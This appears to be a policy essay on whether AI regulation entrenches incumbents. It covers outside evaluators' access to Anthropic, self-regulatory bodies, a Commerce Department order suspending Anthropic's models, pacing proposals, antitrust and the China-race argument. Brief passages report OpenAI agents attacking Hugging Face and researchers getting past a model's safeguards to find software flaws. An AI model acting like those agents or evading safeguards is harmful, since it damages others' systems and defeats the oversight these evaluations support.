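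The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how dependence on access can influence a report even when no company vetoes it. METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but made three visits over six days. They received a fuller set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. OpenAI removed confidential information from the report. According to a Reuters story in The Indian Express, the two groups also changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said nothing else important to their conclusions was lost, and they stood by their findings. But they admitted that concern about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted and edited the report.

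Early negotiations over embedded evaluators seemed to confirm the critics' fears. Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish their main findings "without editorial control". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still asking for strict control over publication. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. By 8 October Anthropic had apparently become more flexible.

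Anthropic announced the terms of METR's access on 15 October. It cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can require cuts in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly object to a cut without revealing what was cut. METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds the designs because METR's staff may also work with its competitors. For the same reason, METR researchers on other projects with Anthropic can't see the embedded team's work.

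These are much better terms than METR had in its spring pilot, and they answer the fear that Anthropic would suppress bad news. They don't fully answer Gyges's objection, because a right to publish is little use once a company ends the arrangement. Anthropic would suffer some embarrassment if it sent METR away, especially once it had shareholders to reassure, but a bank that expelled its examiners would be breaking the law. Amodei moved towards Karpf's position in November, when he included embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation.

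METR's first long report on Anthropic's internal data appeared that month. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic's cuts kept METR from giving its more detailed estimates.

The finding was awkward for Amodei's campaign for pacing, so it is some evidence that METR will publish things Anthropic might dislike. Publishing it wasn't a hard test of METR's independence, though, because investors may be pleased to hear that a company is improving quickly. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions and said that the work had begun well before the embedded programme and was separate from it. A report that led Anthropic to postpone a profitable model would be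 stronger evidence of METR's independence.

#### Anthropic's other evaluators

Anthropic gives outside evaluators three levels of access, and METR has the highest. SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with biological threats, has the lowest and needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes. It is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the risk report that Anthropic released in August. Evaluators at the middle level get more information and can publish without approval, subject to cuts they can publicly dispute. Anthropic says newcomers face stricter terms because they are still learning how its models work, and that it may give SecureBio more freedom after the review.

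Anthropic is also working with Faculty, which belongs to the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic says evaluators should own no shares in it and not depend on it financially or operationally. But in December 2025 Anthropic and Accenture announced a partnership to bring Claude to large businesses, under which Accenture would train about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude. Accenture therefore earns money when companies adopt the models its subsidiary is supposed to assess. Arthur Andersen also sold consulting services to the company it audited, and Congress restricted that practice in 2002. Faculty may be careful and honest, but it has a much clearer commercial conflict than METR.

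### A self-regulator for AI

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed in 2026 an AI industry body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbroking firms. Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities with the public to join FINRA, whereas the White House Accord is voluntary. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises FINRA and must approve most of its rules.

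Members fund FINRA through fees based partly on their revenue, trading and staff size. Its by-laws require more governors from outside the industry than from inside it, and reserve three board seats for small firms, three for large firms and one for medium-sized firms. An AI body that copied these arrangements would treat challengers better than the accord does, because the accord's standards come from meetings of six very large companies.

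FINRA's protection for small firms would be difficult to copy, however. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so a governor from one brokerage rarely knows which rival a new rule will hurt. A body for frontier AI would have perhaps a dozen members, and each would know which rivals a rule would hurt. If only large frontier developers could be members, the body would have no small firms to fill the reserved seats. It would have to offer them to companies still below the membership threshold, which have the most to lose if that threshold is badly set.

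The number of American brokerages fell from about 5,000 in 2007, when FINRA took its present form, to about 3,300 in 2023. This decline doesn't by itself show that self-regulation entrenched large firms, because the financial crisis and the spread of cheap online trading would both have closed small firms under any regulator.

Sacks's complaint that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI" fits FINRA better than it fits Anthropic's June framework. A new brokerage needs FINRA's approval before it opens, which can take up to 180 days, and most brokers must pass its examinations. Anthropic would not require developers in good standing to get such approval. Kahn replied that regulated industries can thrive, and the brokerage industry is an example, but a startup could run out of money while waiting for approval.

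Hassabis's model could avoid most of that problem if membership were automatic for any developer above a size threshold, because the body would then inspect its members without deciding who could join. Congress would still need to pass a law, since a developer could otherwise leave as soon as an inspection went badly. Congress would also have to choose an agency to supervise the body, as the SEC supervises FINRA. That agency would need enough expertise to notice when the members had written a rule to suit themselves.

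### Separating evaluators from the companies they evaluate

Under Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark's 2023 plan for regulatory markets, the government would license private regulators and tell them what results it wanted, such as a maximum acceptable rate of some kind of accident. Every developer would have to hire one of these regulators but could switch to another. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would be one of the regulators' customers.

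The developer still pays its regulator under this plan, and the regulator has a reason to be strict only because the government can take away its licence. Suppose a regulator has five clients that each pay it $10 million a year. If it fails a client and the client leaves, it loses $10 million. If it passes the client improperly and the government finds out, it loses its licence and all $50 million. Considering only that year's income, leniency is more profitable unless the government has more than a one-in-five chance of finding out. With 100 clients, that chance would only have to exceed one in a hundred to make strictness more profitable. Regulatory markets should therefore work better for the thousands of companies that use AI than for the dozen that build frontier models.

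California's SB 813 and AB 1405 address parts of the same problem. The version of SB 813 that Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025 would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI developers. Certified developers would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and property damage. Like Dean Ball's proposal to offer protection from liability in exchange for certification, this favours large companies because their potential liability is greater. Unlike in regulatory markets, developers could choose not to take part. The attorney general could withdraw approval from an organisation that lost its independence, but a strict organisation might still attract no clients.

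In the version of Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 that legislators debated in 2025, auditors who carried out AI audits required by state law would have to register with a state agency and follow rules against conflicts of interest, and members of the public could report misconduct. So far, evaluators have mostly written such conflict-of-interest rules for themselves. METR has its own policy, and *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) describes Apollo Research's. Public registration would help a challenger choose a competent auditor without needing contacts in the small AI safety field.

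Neither bill would stop a developer from choosing its own auditor. A state could prevent this by assigning auditors from the register and paying them from a common fund to which developers contribute in proportion to their revenue. A developer then couldn't dismiss an auditor for an unwelcome report. If twelve audits cost $24 million in total and the covered companies had combined revenue of $200 billion, a company with $500 million in revenue would pay $60,000 instead of an average of $2 million for its own audit. The largest companies would pay most of the cost, and the state would have to make sure they didn't choose the auditors in return.

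## Emergency orders and coordinated slowdowns

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, which set up the 30-day government review of powerful models, stated that it created no licensing requirement. Ten days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence. Anthropic was by then one of the two leading developers, so the case directly tests the claim that urgent measures protect incumbents.

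### Eighteen days without Fable

On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 pm, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It couldn't check its users' nationalities in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

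Commerce used an "is informed" letter, in which export-control officials privately tell a company that it now needs a licence to export something. The requirement applies at once, without public comment. Officials had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict chip sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called the breadth of this one unprecedented. According to Freifeld's report for Reuters, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models.

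Lawyers doubted that using a model over the internet counts as an export. Under American rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it. But Fable's users send questions and receive answers without seeing the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that officials had classified cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal framework at least plausible on its face. He also noted that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, because those controls had not traditionally covered it.

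The two sides also disagreed about the danger. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had got past Fable's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. David Sacks said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic had refused. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic described the flaws as minor and previously known, and said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. It argued that almost no developer could release a new model if held to the same standard.

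Commerce let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos again on 26 June and withdrew the whole order on 30 June. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards for future releases. It had also trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99 per cent of the time. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the restrictions back. Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick's letter gave no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

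In late June, while Anthropic was still under restrictions, two White House offices asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. Sam Altman told employees that officials were approving access "customer by customer", starting with 20 partners, according to Quartz (2026). After more testing and some changes, OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July.

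Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that a White House official insisted OpenAI had never needed permission. That may be true in a narrow sense, but OpenAI had just watched the government take a competitor's product off the market in one evening, and few companies would have risked refusing. The Center for American Progress calls the result a de facto licensing regime.

### Who can negotiate

The most developed criticism of this kind of government, Meyer and Sitaraman's *Presidential Regulation* (2025), predates the order. The two legal scholars describe presidents who regulate the economy directly through national-security, foreign-affairs and emergency powers. A president doesn't have to invite public comment, as agencies usually must, and courts defer to him more. He also decides "which domestic constituencies to favor", they write in a passage that Jotwell quotes.

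The June order doesn't fit their account perfectly, because a department issued it under a statute. But the procedure was hardly more open. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the order and that the law didn't require a review.

Settling with the government took staff and money. Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day, and OpenAI kept experts in Washington to answer questions. Anthropic also promised early access to future models and computing power for joint research with the government. A startup with 30 employees couldn't offer much of this. It might also have to wait for a test, because CAISI, the government's testing centre, was short of money. Its operating budget was $15 million, while Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) cites an estimate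 that the centre needs $84 million a year.

In the licensing example, the large company expected an extra $400 million a month from its new model. Withdrawing that model for 18 days would cost it about $240 million, or 0.5 per cent of annual revenue. A startup with $100 million in revenue and only one model would have nothing to sell for 18 days and lose nearly 5 per cent of its annual revenue. But the startup is less likely to receive such a letter, because its model is less likely to be the most capable on the market.

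While Fable was unavailable, competitors could sell to Anthropic's customers, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Nobody has published figures on how many customers left. The order may have a longer-lasting effect through contracts. Spencer Fane advised businesses to require suppliers to show they could switch models if the government withdrew the one they used. If many businesses did this, challengers would find it easier to win work as a second supplier. Foreign challengers may benefit too. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that some European lawmakers called the order a "kill switch" and wanted Europe to have its own AI.

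So the order itself didn't entrench Anthropic, but the settlement might slightly. As part of it, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for grading how serious a jailbreak is. If officials adopt the scale, newcomers will be subject to a standard that their largest competitors wrote.

The episode also makes it harder to infer a company's motives from its support for regulation. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026) describes executives who had paid for deregulation and now wanted formal rules. A trade group that represents some of the leading AI companies said it wanted them too, although PYMNTS reports that companies feared punishment if they pressed the White House. A statute with published criteria would protect a company from another Friday letter, and an incumbent could want that protection without intending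 to keep challengers out.

The hurry was also avoidable. A Biden-era order had required developers to report whether testers could bypass their safeguards, but Trump had scrapped the requirement. One person familiar with the dispute told Axios that an agreed way to grade such bypasses might have prevented the export controls.

### Amodei's pacing plan

Dario Amodei's "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, argued that progress had sped up sharply since the summer because AI now helps build the next generation of AI. He cited the swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face and warned that a slightly more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed that developers in democratic countries coordinate how fast they advance, in addition to embedded evaluators and talks with China. The New Indian Express' *Who gets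 to set AI’s speed?* explains that the developers would need an antitrust waiver to agree on limits.

In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei turned the plan into an outline for legislation. He asked for risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of frontier development generally. Full recursive self-improvement means a model builds its successor with no human involvement. He still rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that it can be built safely.

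The speed limit would require a developer to wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it to help build the next one. A qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the plan. Amodei compares the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic already follows a 14-day version, which exempts research on safety, security and alignment.

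The effect of such a wait would depend on how much of the research AI does. Suppose a company trains a new frontier model every six months, and each one makes its research 30 per cent faster than the last. A 75-day wait would force it to work with the older model for two and a half months out of six, and it would get about 10 per cent less done. If a model could instead build its successor alone in 30 days, the wait would lengthen each generation to 105 days, three and a half times as long. The rule would therefore have a mild effect today but a severe one if AI took over the research, which is the situation Amodei fears.

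It would also set back the most automated developers the most. METR estimated in November that AI doing AI research may account for about 80 per cent of Anthropic's recent speed-up. A challenger that still relied mainly on human researchers would lose less, and would lose nothing if the law, like Anthropic's own rule, covered only models that advance the frontier. It might even gain, because it could buy the leader's new model and use it for research while the leader had to wait. Legislators would probably want to close that gap.

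Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video startup Argil, objected that rules aimed only at frontier laboratories would let incumbents write the rules and shut out competitors. Such rules would not directly burden a company like Argil. But his worry about who writes them is reasonable, because the burden on challengers depends on whether "frontier" means the best model in the world or the best model a given company has built.

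Enforcement could be a bigger problem. The New Indian Express points out that a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks, from outside, just like one where an AI is answering questions about recipes. If inspectors couldn't tell them apart, a slowdown would hold back honest companies and help dishonest ones, whatever their size.

### Sacks's reply

The day after the first essay, Sacks answered it on X. In his post, which Townhall (2026) quotes at length, he told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and stop if their unreleased models frightened them. He wrote that their two companies had a duopoly at the frontier by market share, revenue growth and capability, and that they claimed their lead was growing. He said they didn't need a regulator's permission, a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", or evaluators to police competitors who weren't at the frontier.

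He also thought that slowing down was good business. A company whose model enabled a damaging cyberattack would face enormous liability, and customers already avoided unpredictable models, so trading some power for reliability would give them what they wanted. Demanding favoured regulations as a condition of slowing down would look like blackmail. If the companies did slow down, they would earn goodwill for the next discussion; otherwise, everyone would know that the essay had been "another bid for regulatory capture" or an election stunt.

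Much of this is right. Some caution is in a company's commercial interest, and a company that delays a dangerous model at its own expense is more believable than one that only asks for a law. His claim of a duopoly also weakens the charge of entrenchment, because a rule that slowed only the two leaders would give everyone else a chance to catch up.

But each leader has to worry about the other. Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI would both rather slow down together than race, but would rather race than slow down alone. If each fears the other won't slow down, both will race. This is a collective-action problem that goodwill doesn't solve. A preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute models such races between two parties. In some conditions, both pause without any agreement. In others, both want to pause but fear that the other won't, or the leader pauses and the laggard overtakes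 it. The New Indian Express applies the preprint's analysis to the United States and China.

Sacks's advice works if each company would pause regardless of what the other did. He gives little reason to think so apart from liability and customer demand, and neither would give a company reason to pause over a danger that mostly threatened other people. In the post that Townhall quotes, he even suggests that the easiest way for the two companies to avoid superintelligence is to agree not to build it. But an agreement between two leading competitors about what they will build could get them into trouble under antitrust law.

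Even a pact between the two might not hold, because Google was close behind. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and late November. When Anthropic suggested in June that the world should have the option of a slowdown, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* that there was no chance of one, partly because "Elon Musk would never slow down". Musk endorsed Amodei's September essay, but his three-word post on X didn't commit him to anything.

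### A worked example

Suppose one developer leads another by 5 points on a capability index, and both gain 15 points a year. The table shows their positions after six months under different rules.

| Rule | Leader gains | Follower gains | Position after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody slows down | 7.5 | 7.5 | Leader ahead by 5 |
| Only the leader halts | 0 | 7.5 | Follower ahead by 2.5 |
| Everyone halts | 0 | 0 | Leader ahead by 5 |
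| Everyone goes at half speed | 3.75 | 3.75 | Leader ahead by 5 |
| Nobody may pass the leader's present level | 0 | 5 | Level |

A leader that halts alone loses its lead after four months. If the two companies halt together but a third company that is 8 points behind the leader carries on, it will be only half a point behind after six months.

The example assumes that progress is steady, that a halted company learns nothing and then resumes at its old speed, and that the follower doesn't depend on copying the leader. None of these assumptions would hold for real companies. A halted company could still do useful research on paper, and a follower that trains on the leader's outputs would slow down once the leader did.

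A halt for everyone preserves the gap in points but may lengthen it in time. At 15 points a year, the follower needs four months to reach the leader's present level. At half that speed, it needs eight. If entrenchment means that challengers take longer to match the leader's best model, a general slowdown entrenches the leader for as long as it lasts. Meanwhile, the leader keeps selling its better model. Manton (2026), in *Anthropic self-improvement, pause*, made this point about Anthropic's June proposal, calling it "pretty convenient" for a company with billions of dollars coming in to want its competitors to pause.

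The result also depends on which developer would otherwise improve faster. Suppose the leader is 5 points ahead. If the follower improves by 20 points a year and the leader by 15, the follower would draw level in a year, and a six-month halt for everyone would delay that to eighteen months. If those rates are reversed, the halt would keep the lead at 5 points instead of letting it grow to 7.5. Sacks noted that Anthropic and OpenAI claim their lead is widening because their models help build the next ones. If that is true, a halt for everyone would help challengers.

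Challengers fare much better under a limit on capability than under a limit on speed, because they can keep improving until they reach the capability limit. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing roughly as a capability limit, in which the control is over when AI above a specified capability level gets developed. Amodei's plan contains elements of both. A rule that blocks training when safeguards lag behind capabilities mainly restrains the leader, whereas an agreed limit on everyone's rate of progress would preserve the leader's advantage.

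### What competitors may agree on

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output without considering their benefits. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to competition. A company that decides on its own to slow down isn't part of any agreement, so Sacks is right that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI needs permission to do that.

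A joint slowdown is much riskier under antitrust law. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for conspiring to hold back the development and installation of pollution-control equipment, and later settled the case. Laboratories that agreed to delay a new generation of models could face the same kind of accusation. They would argue that the delay made people safer, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 1978. A professional society had forbidden engineers to compete on price, claiming that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that a defence can't rest on the idea that competition itself is unreasonable.

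Competitors may cooperate in many other ways. They can usually share safety research and information about attacks, and in 2014 the government said that properly designed exchanges about cyber threats were unlikely to cause antitrust problems. They can also write technical standards, if they don't rig the process. In a case the Supreme Court decided in 1988, makers of steel electrical conduit had recruited 230 people to join a standards body and vote down a plastic alternative, ostensibly for safety reasons. The Court refused to give the steel makers antitrust immunity, and closed developers that wrote a safety standard to exclude open-weight models could be denied it too.

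Companies can also legally lobby together, even for a law that would hurt their competitors. The Supreme Court established this in 1961, in a case that truckers brought over a joint campaign by the railways. Amodei and Altman can therefore ask Congress to limit the pace of AI development, even though agreeing on a limit between themselves could violate antitrust law.

Amodei therefore had a real legal reason to ask for help. The Justice Department could say in advance that it didn't intend to sue, but that wouldn't bind state governments or private plaintiffs, who can claim three times their losses. Congress could pass an exemption, perhaps modelled on the Defense Production Act, which lets companies defend themselves against antitrust claims by showing that they acted under a voluntary agreement the government sponsored for national defence. Federal officials used the Act to coordinate medical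 supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic.

The danger Sacks calls a "cartel" is still real. Two companies that know neither will release a better model for six months have less reason to cut prices, even if they never discuss prices. Executives who meet to compare training schedules will also learn about each other's products. An exemption could reduce these risks if it covered only the speed of frontier training, required officials to attend the meetings, and expired unless Congress renewed it. Challengers should have a say in the terms, since a limit that suits two companies with finished models may not suit a third that is about to train its first.

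### The proposed ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Sacks evidently had Sanders's position in mind when he contrasted pacing with "shut it all down". Supporters of a ban appeal to the same urgency as Amodei, often more strongly, but a ban would prohibit what the leading developers are spending their money to build.

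In the worked example, suppose the law sets a ceiling 10 points above the leader's present level. The leader reaches it in eight months and the follower in twelve. After that, neither can pull ahead, and they have to compete on price, reliability and service. Investors who valued Anthropic for the enormous market it might serve with much better models would have to reconsider that valuation. The incumbents would keep their customers, chips and data centres, which could still protect them against newcomers. But they would lose the prospect of an ever-growing technical lead, which is probably worth far more.

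The details could reverse this. There is no agreed test for superintelligence, so a government might instead ban large training runs or require permission for them. If it let companies with existing licences continue and refused everyone else, the ban would become the licensing system that Gans and Howard feared. A ban that applied equally to everyone would be very hard to explain as a favour to incumbents.

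Amodei's rejection of a pause is consistent with self-interest, because a long pause could ruin Anthropic's plans. It is also consistent with his stated belief that careful developers can build powerful AI safely. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing on thezvi, complains that Amodei doesn't explain that belief, and wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. Amodei's answer would help show which explanation is right, because such a pause would remove the fear that authoritarian states would get ahead.

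### What the companies' own pauses did

Anthropic has slowed down on its own more than once. It held back its Mythos models from February to June 2026 because they were too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. In November he announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. He said it would also hold back general releases of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse.

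If Anthropic's lead were 5 points, as in the example, six weeks without any progress would shrink it by about 1.7 points, or a third. The actual loss is probably smaller, because Anthropic's researchers kept working. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a field where the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* gives the best sceptical account. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the training begin. The company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale, which listed the cost of such safety measures among the risks to investors. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic delayed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But Anthropic alone decides when the pause ends. An embedded evaluator who could see the training schedule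 might at least confirm the dates.

Customers have seen little sign of a slowdown so far. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay, and OpenAI announced GPT-6 Sol minutes later. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November, with Mythos limited to vetted organisations. "We called for pacing, not pausing," Dianne Penn, who runs product management for Anthropic's research, told CNBC.

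OpenAI may be holding models back too. Freedom Bunker cites people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, who said in November that both companies had unreleased models far more capable than their public ones and too dangerous to release. If so, the two companies' lead is larger than it appears from their public models, and challengers could match their products while still trailing their unreleased models.

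Rivals kept releasing new models. Google said the last of its autumn models, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on an index of coding agents. On 4 November, the Chinese company Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came within 0.6 points of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index. Neither result shows that the pauses helped them, because both companies would have released new models anyway. The January delay will affect competition only when Anthropic's next model reaches customers later than it otherwise would have.

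Investors didn't treat the delay as a serious loss. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning of the announcement, though index funds had to buy them that day for an unrelated reason.

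## The race with China as an argument against regulation

Amodei rejects a pause partly because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first. The Trump administration has used the same fear to oppose much milder measures. In the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), David Sacks and two other officials wrote that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance". They expected the country with the largest AI ecosystem to set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. That December, President Trump said in an executive order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that to win, American AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation".

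Leading developers had already made similar arguments. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes OpenAI's March 2025 warning to the government about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030" and Google's claim that policy decisions will determine the outcome of a global competition.

Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that onerous regulation "would not only unfairly benefit incumbents" but also paralyse a very promising technology. If he is right, the same policies would help the United States win the race with China and help challengers compete with incumbents.

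The argument has four premises:

1. It matters a great deal whether the United States or China leads in AI.
2. The American lead is small enough to lose.
3. Regulation would slow American developers enough to lose it.
4. Losing the lead would do more harm than the regulation would prevent.

### Whether the premises are true

The AI Now Institute has questioned why an American lead would be good for anyone else. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) quotes its observation that people commonly justify the urgency of beating China with the "nationalist assumption" that the United States would give its AI better values. That assumption is open to doubt, since American agencies could also use AI for surveillance or war. But someone who distrusts both governments may still fear the Chinese one more, because it faces no competitive elections or independent courts.

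Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, doubts that the US and China are racing in the way American officials describe. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) warned in *An AI race for strategic advantage* that even talk of a race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage, apparently from his 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which says the story of a US-China race for dominance "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction". On this account, almost all promoters of the strong version of this story are in the West, and the real race to AGI is mostly among American companies. Many prominent promoters also stand to gain from the investment and permissive rules that the story justifies.

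*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise finds that China isn't obviously trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, at least in public. China may feel compelled to race, it adds, if the American account of a race becomes widely accepted. However, The Hill reported in July 2025 that outside observers generally thought the administration wasn't exaggerating the race or the importance of winning it.

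Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a race. There is little public evidence that Beijing is rushing to build superintelligence. But Chinese developers clearly compete with American ones, and Moonshot's latest model nearly matched GPT-6 Astra on one index. This shows that the American lead is small, but whether losing it would be a disaster depends much more on what the Chinese government wants to do with AI than on the size of the lead.

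Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, sets aside whether the race is real and argues that deregulation couldn't win it. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months, and reasons that a country shouldn't give up lasting protection for an advantage that disappears so quickly. A supporter of the race argument could use the same figures to argue for deregulation, because a small lead is easier to lose. And if AI starts building its own successors, a lead of a few months could grow.

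Abiri also thinks that well-designed rules often help innovation. He credits environmental standards with creating the electric carmakers Tesla and BYD, and cites a review that found that environmental regulation generally had small effects on competitiveness. But he concedes that much of the research concerns environmental rules. The study of the GDPR and apps found a large fall in the number of new apps, though neither cars nor phone apps are a good guide to frontier models.

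The effect of regulation on the race depends on how much it slows American developers. Suppose American models lead by 8 points on a capability index, and developers in both countries gain 15 points a year. A disclosure law that slowed the Americans by 1 per cent would reduce their gain by 0.15 points a year, so the lead would last more than fifty years. A rule that slowed them by 20 per cent would erase the lead in under three years, and a six-month halt would erase nearly all of it by the time the halt ended. The race argument is therefore a serious objection to a long pause by one country, but a very weak one to a disclosure law like California's SB 53.

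Some rules would even help preserve the lead. The EU requires developers to protect models with systemic risk from theft, which makes it harder for a foreign government to copy them. Abiri makes a broader claim, that removing safeguards helps adversaries conduct information warfare now and spreads the ability to make biological weapons later. He is right that a race to deploy unsafe systems could leave everyone worse off, but he goes too far in treating deregulation as always bad for security, since abolishing a useless test would save time without making anyone less safe.

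### Four groups with different interests

The race argument has supported policies that affect laboratories, their suppliers and their challengers differently.

| Policy | Leading laboratories | Cloud and chip firms | Start-ups | Open projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium on state laws (failed) | Would have escaped state safety laws | Little direct effect | Would have escaped many rules on uses of AI | Similar to start-ups |
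| December 2025 order on state laws | Fewer or weaker safety bills | Little direct effect | Some relief from rules on uses | Little direct effect |
| Action Plan on computing and open models | More competition | More demand, but less power over customers | Cheaper computing, if the plan works | Official support |
| Faster data-centre permits | More computing | Largest direct gain | Lower rents for chips, if supply grows enough | Same as start-ups |
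| Federal contracts | Revenue and reputation | Hosting fees and chip sales | Some work on specialised products | Little so far |
| Freedom to train on copyrighted works (requested) | Lower legal and licensing costs | Little direct effect | Data they could not afford to license | Data they could not afford to license |
| Chip export controls | Weaker Chinese rivals | Lost sales in China | Fewer good Chinese models to build on | Fewer good Chinese models to build on |

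### Overriding state laws

In its March 2025 submission, OpenAI asked the federal government to give developers relief from state AI laws if they joined a voluntary partnership with the government. This would have suited companies with staff in Washington better than start-ups without any. House Republicans soon proposed a simpler measure, a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the race to China, and the House passed the moratorium on 22 May as part of a budget bill. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

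The moratorium would have stopped California from enforcing SB 53. That would have freed the largest developers from the law's main duties, but small challengers would have gained almost nothing because they were already exempt from those duties. But the moratorium would also have blocked many state rules on how employers, landlords and clinics use AI, and that would have helped start-ups that sell to those customers.

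In November, Republicans looked for another way to block state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), and on 11 December Trump signed his order. A president can't repeal a state law, so the order relies on pressure. It told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the commerce secretary to identify the "onerous" ones. States with such laws would lose access to some federal broadband money. Trump also asked for a bill to override conflicting state laws, but told his advisers that it should not override laws on child safety, data-centre infrastructure or states' own use of AI.

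The order justifies this partly by saying that start-ups find it especially hard to comply with fifty different regimes. The administration's conduct in Utah doesn't fit that justification. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes HB 286, a Republican bill whose heaviest duties would have fallen on developers earning at least $500 million a year. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Its defeat mainly benefited companies that could easily have afforded to write the safety plans it required.

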